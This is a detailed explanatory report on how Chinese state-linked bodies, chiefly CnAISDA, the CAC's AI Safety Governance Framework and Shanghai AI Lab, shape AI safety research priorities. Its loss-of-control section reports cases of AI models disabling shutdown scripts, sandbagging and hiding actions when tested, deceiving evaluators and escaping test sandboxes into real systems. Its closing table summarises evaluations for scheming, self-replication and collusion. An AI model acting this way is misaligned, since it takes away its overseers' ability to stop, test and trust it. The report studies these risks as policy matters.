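# How China's state-linked bodies, including CnAISDA, shape AI safety research priorities

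## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the state bodies around it

Ministries, universities, state laboratories and a few well-connected scientists all influence China's research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and no single agency directs it. In February 2025 eight Chinese institutions also launched a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests for or coordinates work on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023.

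Four central government departments matter most here. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and online content, and on generative AI it has focused mainly on keeping politically sensitive material out of models' output. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industry and oversees two of CnAISDA's members. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy, and in 2021 it published ethical norms requiring that AI always stay under human control. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is more an economic planner than a regulator, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety and convenes Chinese and foreign experts.

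Universities are also part of this system. Their presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and their research priorities stay in line with national ones, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

The Chinese term *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing models from escaping human control, preventing cyberattacks, or preventing chatbots from giving politically unacceptable answers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that contacts close to the regulators told them the term in practice means security and control of information.

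A state-linked body can steer researchers through money and appointments, rules and standards, or access to foreign counterparts. CnAISDA's influence on them depends on which of these it has.

### From rival bids to a network

Once Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes (AISIs), several Chinese groups wanted to become China's. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. A Shanghai group launched in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs and which functions roughly as the city's AISI, followed in September. That same month, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*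 (2025) points out that one of them, online since at least September 2024, used CnAISDA's current Chinese name and named nobody behind it. The party leadership had called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, which some observers read as a hint that an official institute was coming.

China had still not announced an AI safety institute in November 2024, when the US Commerce Department convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. It is still unclear why China was absent. DigiChina mentions several possible reasons, including bureaucratic friction, the organisers' wish to keep to like-minded partners, and Beijing's fear of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

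CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the event. Xue Lan, dean of the Tsinghua institute, said there that CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with AI safety institutes around the world, according to the Tsinghua institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Guests included people from the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum.

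The eight founding institutions are of three kinds:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- think tanks under MIIT: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the larger player in AI policy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

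Unlike the other bodies, CCID has little to do with AI in particular. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and does testing for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that it may be there to argue for industrial development against the safety advocates.

Neither the Beijing institute nor the Shanghai group of 2024 got a seat of its own, although Zeng appears among CnAISDA's experts. Singer and colleagues infer from CnAISDA's design that the government chose a network to avoid raising one institution above the others, as a single new agency would have done. Each institution has its own patrons and claim to expertise. In a network, they all keep their laboratories and budgets, and the government can decide later who should test models, or whether anyone should. Singer and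 colleagues cite no official who gave this motive, but their inference is plausible. Canada, France and India had already built their AISIs out of existing institutions, and Graylin and colleagues see the same pattern of overlapping bodies in Chinese policy on semiconductors and quantum technology.

### Staff, money and a sponsor

The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models itself, for instance to see whether they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, research teams or separate budget. Its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. Three members (CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI) evaluate models, but they did so before CnAISDA existed and do so under their own names.

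This had not changed by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but the same three researchers wrote that article, so it updates their earlier account without independently confirming it. In July 2026 the Tsinghua institute still described CnAISDA as a collaborative network, named the same eight founders, and mentioned no secretariat, director or funds. CnAISDA could still have unannounced funding, but a staff of any size would probably have left some trace by now, such as a report or a test result under its name.

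CnAISDA's sponsor within the government is also a matter of inference. At the launch, its leaders claimed government support, but no official confirmed it. Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC was a possible patron. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the NDRC, said that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's speech makes the guess about the NDRC more plausible, but he did not say which department gave the support. If it was the NDRC, CnAISDA's patron is the ministry responsible for economic growth, and the CAC, which writes the binding rules on AI content, has no visible role in the association.

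The name fits that picture, since the English version puts "safety" first while the Chinese version, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Singer and colleagues think the order may be deliberate, with safety emphasised for foreign audiences and development for domestic ones. The official line in China is that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight, and a name with only *anquan* would have departed from it. The word order is weak evidence, though, because the organisers did not use it consistently. Tsinghua's own English report on the Paris launch has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph.

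### What the founders asked researchers to study

At the launch, CnAISDA circulated a six-point initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. The initiative is the closest the network has come to publishing a research agenda.

The first point is that the United Nations should be the central platform for consultation, with AISIs in a supporting role, and that the world should track the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The second covers disinformation and misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime. The fourth is a call for shared work on standards and regulation, and the sixth is a call for leading AI countries to help others build capacity, including platforms for safety testing.

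The third and fifth points cover most of the research. Under these points, scientists and governments should reach a scientific consensus on risks and on "red lines", limits that AI systems must not cross. They should also set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Countries should spend more on safety technology, form international research networks, draw up joint scientific plans, and appoint expert panels to identify and assess risks.

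The English text refers to "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese text says only that there should be early warning (预警) about such systems and doesn't mention a threshold. The difference matters for research because setting a threshold requires someone to choose a dangerous capability, build a test for it and decide what score triggers a warning. A general call for warnings doesn't require any of this work. The difference may just be the result of loose translation.

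Even the weaker version goes further than some other countries did at the time. CnAISDA's first public document included existential risk, while France and India had announced their AISIs a month earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced systems might be hard to control.

The initiative, however, is not binding. It uses the verbs "encourage", "call on" and "urge", and it commits no funding, sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks, even to the eight members. Not all state-linked experts share its ranking of risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank later acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

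### The company safety commitments

The most concrete text to appear under CnAISDA's name is a set of company promises that it did not originate. On 24 December 2024, seven weeks before CnAISDA's Paris launch, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed "AI Safety Commitments" from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models (for example by red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight, and advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and AI in robots and other physical machines.

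CAICT then asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were doing this, with no penalty for failing to respond, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks as references. Concordia AI notes that the international commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are also voluntary, but put more weight on defining the level of risk at which a developer must act.

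In July 2025 CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC, the conference's first main session on the subject. The organisers released a revised version of the commitments there. It left the first five unchanged, added a seventh that commits firms to take part in international dialogue, and changed the sixth, which is about research. The sixth now covers preventing risks in "frontier fields", without defining those risks, and better assessment of abuse in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions agents or robots. The new wording is broader than the old and gives a company's research team less guidance on what to do.

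It is not entirely clear who signed the second time. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI counts five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original 17, which would include DeepSeek. Both may be right if the official website kept the old names and added the new ones, whether or not the earlier firms signed again. Either way, there is no sign that anyone could oblige DeepSeek, then the best-known Chinese developer, to sign the new text.

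The website summarised 43 common practices among the companies, but in terms too generic to show what any one firm does. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them as of October 2025.

MIIT and the bodies linked to it handle the follow-up to the commitments. An MIIT official and CAICT's president attended the industry alliance's plenary meeting in Beijing in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has also invited companies to register for its own safety assessments this year. CnAISDA presented the commitments to a larger audience, at an event where Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton spoke, but CAICT collects the companies' responses.

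### The 2026 workshop and the standards committees

CnAISDA met foreign experts in Shanghai again on 18 July 2026, this time behind closed doors. More than 70 people attended its evening workshop on the evaluation of frontier AI, safety standards and international cooperation, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the programme. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who heads two Tsinghua institutes, presented his team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about benchmarking, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab spoke about a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", a scheme for grading safety capability. The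 participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, which suggests that even the people involved have not settled the matter.

The subject matter has narrowed since the Paris initiative, from red lines and existential risk to test methods and the mutual recognition of standards. This is arguably progress, because nobody can enforce a red line without a way to test whether it has been crossed.

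CnAISDA's work also overlaps with that of bodies that have more authority. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, listed "AI security capability maturity assessment" among its priorities for 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a standards group that first met on 31 March, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The other vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry, and the state's information security testing centre. CnAISDA's website lists both Zhou and Wei among its leading figures. The same people therefore discuss evaluation with foreigners through CnAISDA and write Chinese standards in the other group, but they work alongside the security agencies only in the standards group. Ideas could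 pass between the two in either direction, but Zhou's influence on standards comes from chairing the standards group and does not depend on CnAISDA.

### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that CnAISDA would soon lose its role. Premier Li Qiang had just proposed a global AI organisation based in Shanghai, and Geopolitechs expected this organisation to become China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, while the CAC handled only domestic rules.

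On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and President Xi Jinping presented the organisation at WAIC the next day. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an intergovernmental body outside the UN system. According to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), China ratified the agreement in November, when its foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38.

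So far the prediction has not come true. CnAISDA held its workshop two days after the signing, and Tsinghua's 22 July account of it still describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with AI safety institutions elsewhere. The two bodies also do different things. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as capacity building in developing countries, matching AI supply with demand, and support for the UN. Its members are states, most of which have no frontier developer to test. CnAISDA talks to specialists from countries that have not joined WAICO, most of which do have frontier developers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies like the Global Partnership on AI, which is separate from the AISI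 network.

Geopolitechs could still be right, for two reasons. First, WAICO's founding agreement names safe AI as an aim, and the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, which is close to the mutual recognition on CnAISDA's programme. Second, the political weight is all on WAICO's side, with a treaty, a headquarters and Xi's own endorsement. Veronika Blablová observes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little is yet known about WAICO's funding or how it will work. If its first work programme includes evaluating frontier models, it will compete with CnAISDA.

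### What CnAISDA can steer

There is no evidence that CnAISDA shapes research priorities through funding or appointments. It has announced no grants, and universities, ministries and local governments appoint the leaders of its member institutions. Individual members and the committees they sit on hold the power over rules and standards.

CnAISDA does have access to foreign counterparts. It has had a launch at an international summit, a plenary with Hinton and other leading foreign scientists, and a closed workshop with visitors from at least six countries. A young researcher at a member institution who wants foreign colleagues to notice her work has a reason to choose evaluation or benchmarks, because those are the subjects on the programme. It is unknown whether anyone has changed topic for this reason.

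The access also has limits. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. This is likely to discourage technical work with at least one founding member. More importantly, CnAISDA can offer Chinese researchers a way to meet their foreign counterparts, but nothing suggests that it could stop them from meeting without it. In the same week as its 2025 plenary, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held their own workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Yao and Xue were signing joint statements with Western scientists before CnAISDA existed.

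## Government documents: the AI Safety Governance Framework and the priorities it sets

CnAISDA cannot tell researchers what to study. The CAC has somewhat more power to do so because it regulates the companies that build AI. Since 2024 it has overseen the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official catalogue of the risks it wants those companies to address. The standards committee TC260 publishes a new version every September during China's cybersecurity week: 1.0 in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

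The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Its effect on research depends on what standards committees, testers and regulators do with it.

### Who writes it

The CAC guides the work, but the drafters have changed. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 collected contributions to the first version from across the AI industry and research community, partly so that companies would accept the result. In 2025 the national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, organised the drafting. The official notice for the third version, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that TC260 worked with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and other research institutes and companies that it does not name.

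The English text of version 1.0 has no list of contributors. Version 2.0 has one, and Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it includes the country's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Neither company is a member of CnAISDA. The state newspaper China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, which is a member, explained version 2.0 in a commentary on the CAC's website. The CAC evidently trusted someone from the laboratory to interpret the text, but this does not show that the laboratory helped write it.

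CnAISDA's members have a more certain role in the next stage, standard-setting, because Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai hold posts in the standards group. The framework's contents become obligations mainly through standards.

### How guidance becomes pressure

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. They expect China to turn its own guidance into binding standards and rules much faster.

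The history of version 1.0 supports them. It called for visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. Four months later, in January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards that would put the framework into practice, and by October 2025 some labelling standards were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The labelling standards, however, dealt with content, which the CAC already regulated. Standards for stopping a model that resists shutdown may take much longer, partly because there is no agreed way to test for it.

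Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as a substitute for legislation. The CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and the framework lets it keep its influence in the meantime.

Testing is another source of pressure on research priorities. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre told CCTV that the system still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Both men work for bodies that helped draft version 3.0 of the framework. A research group that wanted to be useful to the CAC could take Wang's list as a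 set of projects.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in another CCTV report, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that version 3.0 is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it. A company that expects them to do so has a reason to pay for work on the risks in the catalogue. University groups probably feel less pressure because they have no product for the CAC to inspect.

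### What each version added

All three versions sort risks into classes, propose technical countermeasures, and then set out governance measures for the government, industry and the public. A table at the end of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) links the risks to both kinds of measures. For poor explainability, for instance, it lists a technical instruction to make models' reasoning clearer and a governance measure to advance research on the subject.

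Version 1.0 lists 26 risks in two classes. Thirteen are inherent in the technology, such as bias, unreliable output and stolen data, and thirteen come from its use, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. TC260 added a third class, for indirect effects on society, only in 2025, although Geopolitechs attributes it to Version 1.0.

The list shows how broad the word *anquan* is. The inherent risks include "certain countries" using export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software, and the matching governance measure includes joint development of AI chips. A processor designer in China can therefore cite the framework to say that the work is about AI safety.

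Version 2.0 added a third class, "derivative" risks, which covers job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and harm to education and innovation. According to SESEC, TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and rewrote the safety guidelines to follow a system's life cycle. Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

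According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They found the remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to having developers better assess how flaws spread from one model to the next. They also say version 2.0 covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in more depth. It does describe the danger in more detail, but one of the safeguards they quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words.

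The main addition in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is its material on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, using software tools and other services. Agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines with AI in them) now have their own risk categories. A new appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading risks. The principle on international cooperation names WAICO as a platform but does not mention CnAISDA.

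### Loss of control in the three texts

Every version of the framework includes loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The drafters changed their treatment of it more than their treatment of most other risks.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists loss of human control over AI last among its 26 risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The entry is one sentence about the possibility that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework's table gives only one technical countermeasure for this risk, efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such controls are sensible for a power grid, but they would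 do little about a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

Version 2.0 made the scenario more specific by adding that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then acquire resources and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. Under the framework, humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote an explainer of the framework, considered the attention to existential risk one of the most important updates.

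A circuit breaker works only if somebody notices the emergency in time and the system doesn't stop them from using it. Version 3.0 comes closer to addressing this problem because it discusses loss of control as something models have already begun to do. Under the risks inherent in models, it adds that a model may gain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

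A box beside the entry gives three kinds of reported case:

- models that kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script
- models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or concealed what they had done
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, and entered real systems outside it

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no developer. They resemble two incidents from the summer of 2026 that The Straits Times mentions: escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 evaded a British test sandbox.

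The AI Safety Governance Framework concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for keeping models controllable, interrupting them, and trusting the results of safety tests. These are recognisable research topics, unlike self-awareness in the 2024 text. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a model disables a shutdown script.

Version 3.0 also keeps the older scenario. The introduction to the risk chapter includes an escape from human control among the derivative risks, alongside effects on society and the environment. Loss of control therefore appears in two places, once for models that misbehave now and once for AI that humanity might no longer be able to govern. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the university's security studies centre, helps explain why. It reports that Chinese literature had no established definition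 of loss of control for AI, and that the ordinary Chinese word can mean either that a thing stops working as people intend or that people lose the ability to manage it. The two places in version 3.0 roughly match these two senses. The first kind is much easier to turn into a standard, because a tester can observe it in a single model.

### Recursive improvement and the "first task"

The preface to version 3.0 contains a stronger warning than anything in version 1.0. It says AI is already showing signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It warns that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

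On the next page, the statement of principles makes promoting innovation in AI the "first task" (第一要务). The same sentence calls preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Version 1.0 had nearly the same pair of phrases, so the official ranking has not changed despite two years of growing concern about loss of control. Version 3.0 does not call for slower AI development, although such calls were coming from the United States that same month. Its principles instead favour regulatory "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can try new technology and make mistakes.

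Wen defends this position in a longer text of his CCTV interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He argues that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and that regulators should demand more when they find a higher risk and less when they find a lower one. He also argues that unsafe innovation isn't really effective because of the damage it does. This approach works for risks that emerge gradually, but it is less convincing for the sudden leap in intelligence that TC260 described in version 2.0, since regulators might not have time to raise their demands.

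The ranking also makes some kinds of safety research easier to justify than others. Work on monitoring, containment or reliable shutdown helps companies deploy more capable systems, so it serves both the first task and the goal. A study concluding that developers should stop training larger models would be hard to fit into the framework, although version 3.0 calls for active research on common rules for dealing with catastrophic risks.

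### Content and political risks

Version 1.0 gives far more space to content and politics than to loss of control. Three entries deal directly with content and politics, and they total about 160 words in the English text, compared with 32 for the entry on loss of control. One covers false or illegal output, which the framework treats as a threat to "ideological security" among other things. Another covers "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their habits and preferences. The third covers "cognitive warfare", the use of fake news and social media bots to shape opinion and interfere in other countries.

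To counter cognitive warfare, TC260 called for more research and development on technology for testing AI-generated content. It did not call for new research in any of its other countermeasures for risks in the use of AI.

By 2026, the framework listed application risks in a different order. Version 1.0 began with the safety of information and content, while version 3.0 begins with agents, then robots, then cyberattacks, including attacks that an agent launches by itself while pursuing a legitimate goal. In version 3.0's section on models, illegal output appears mainly as a result of attacks or bad training data. Version 3.0 also has a separate entry and a box on models that disobey.

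The number of pages given to a risk is a poor guide to enforcement, however. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and companies with limited safety staff will presumably deal with binding rules first. The best counterevidence is a set of guidelines on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued jointly in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The CAC has thus started to write more specific rules about control, though they concern agents in use more than the training of frontier models.

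### What the leadership has said

The framework repeats a lot of language from the Communist Party leadership. The Party's Third Plenum decision of July 2024 called for an AI safety supervision system in a passage on public safety, next to cybersecurity. TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework two months later. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

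Xi returned to these systems in his WAIC speech in July 2026 and said that AI must always remain under human control. The state news agency Xinhua (新华社) quotes the passage in its commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Principle 1.5 of version 3.0, on preventing loss of control, reproduces the passage almost word for word.

Here the drafters were clearly following Xi, but earlier documents may also have influenced him. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before the speech, and the science ministry's ethical norms had required human control since 2021. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the idea from either text. Either way, researchers proposing work on human control of AI can now cite the country's leader, which gives their proposals political protection that a proposal on, say, deceptive models alone would not have.

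State Security Minister Chen Yixin ranked the dangers differently in an essay for a CAC magazine, published on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists political security first among his concerns. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, which he called a direct threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security". He then turned to software vulnerabilities and malicious code. The Straits Times reports that he also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

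Chen's emphasis is unsurprising, since his ministry is responsible for counter-intelligence, and he doesn't speak for TC260. But the same regulator published his essay and the framework within two days of each other, and both are about AI *anquan*. Chen's examples are of people using AI against the Chinese state, which he would counter with better detection and defence, while the new parts of version 3.0 address risks from the model itself. A government that takes both kinds of risk seriously could still spend most of its money on countering hostile uses of AI.

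### Research tasks without a budget

Version 1.0 has a separate heading for explainability, under which it calls for people to "organize and conduct research" on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction in AI decisions, so that unintended decisions do not cause harm. It also calls on developers to produce reliable alignment algorithms, which are methods for making a model's behaviour match human values and intentions. Schools and research institutes are to train safety specialists, including in autonomous driving and brain-computer interfaces.

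The text assigns no funding, deadline or responsible agency to these requests. TC260 writes standards and does not run a grant programme, so scientists who want public money for such work have to apply elsewhere, for example to the National Natural Science Foundation of China or the science ministry. Those funders can choose their topics without following TC260's catalogue. A funding call for research on models that resist shutdown would be much stronger evidence of a state priority than the box in version 3.0, because it would commit money to the work.

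## Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI: who sets their research agendas

TC260 lists research tasks but doesn't fund them. Shanghai AI Lab has state backing and its own researchers, and since 2025 it has tested about thirty models for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI, which describes itself as independent, helped write the method behind those tests. The lab and Concordia study much the same risks despite their very different relationships with the state.

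### A city laboratory with national ambitions

Gong Zheng, then acting mayor of Shanghai, unveiled Shanghai AI Lab at the World AI Conference on 11 July 2020. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan were signed at the same ceremony, so the lab began as part of the city's industrial policy.

Shanghai AI Lab describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute" in *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, on China University Jobs. China gives institutes of this type more freedom over hiring and money than traditional academies have. The lab's stated vision covers original theory, key technologies and an impact on industry, healthcare and education. It doesn't mention safety, but safety does appear in the lab's hiring. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research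 talent* (2025) lists trustworthy AI as one of five fields, alongside large models, embodied intelligence, AI for science, and AI systems and data.

The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality says it gives long-term funding to new-type institutes that take on strategic tasks. Shanghai AI Lab fits that description, but this is a general policy and does not establish how much the lab receives or what it promised in return. If the lab is funded on these terms, its managers can plan years ahead, and the city influences the lab mostly by deciding which tasks are strategic.

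Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, was chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. MERICS's *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* dates his appointment to July 2024, while Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* dates it to April. It is unclear which office chose him, though it was probably a government one.

### The 45-degree line

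The lab's guiding principle on safety comes from four of its own researchers, including Zhou. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, December 2024) proposes that safety should advance at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, this progress would follow a 45-degree line. Yang and colleagues allow some deviation from the line, but they think actual development has fallen far below it, and they call the result "crippled AI".

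Shanghai AI Lab's "AI-45° Law" is a recommendation that AI capability and safety advance in balance, represented by a 45-degree line on a graph. Capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can measure the angle, and a company could claim to be on the line by choosing easy safety tests. The principle also doesn't specify whether a developer should speed up safety research or slow work on capability when safety lags. That makes it easy to reconcile with the official position that development and *anquan* (safety and security) deserve equal weight.

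Yang and colleagues do attach a research programme to the principle. It has three layers, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from seeing patterns, through intervening, to imagining what would have happened otherwise:

- approximate alignment, which means training a model on examples that fit human values or making it "unlearn" harmful material
- intervention, which covers human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings
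- reflection, in which a model examines its own reasoning and considers the results of choices it did not make

Most methods in the first two layers were already standard in the international literature. The third layer is more speculative, and the closest existing example Yang and colleagues could offer was an early version of OpenAI's o1 model.

### Red lines and yellow lines

In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI turned these ideas into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is separate from the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, though both have since reached version 2.0.

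A red line in the lab's framework is an unacceptable outcome, such as a mass-casualty attack that a model made possible. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator that a model has an ability that could contribute to such an outcome. To draw a yellow line, the researchers describe a concrete threat by specifying where someone uses the model, who or what causes the harm, and which ability the harm requires.

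The lines divide models into three zones. A developer may deploy a green model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls. This goes further than the government's framework, which doesn't call for slower development even in its third version. However, the lab is not a regulator and cannot force a company to suspend either one.

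The lab posted its first test results on 22 July 2025 and revised them four days later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 18 language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen of the models had openly downloadable weights, and none of the 18 reached a red zone.

| Risk area | Verdict on the 18 models, July 2025 | Updated in February 2026 |
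|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All below the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow zone not ruled out for most | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All below the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
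| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No |

Chen and colleagues also found that newer models had gradually declining safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

### Chemical weapons, from test to verdict

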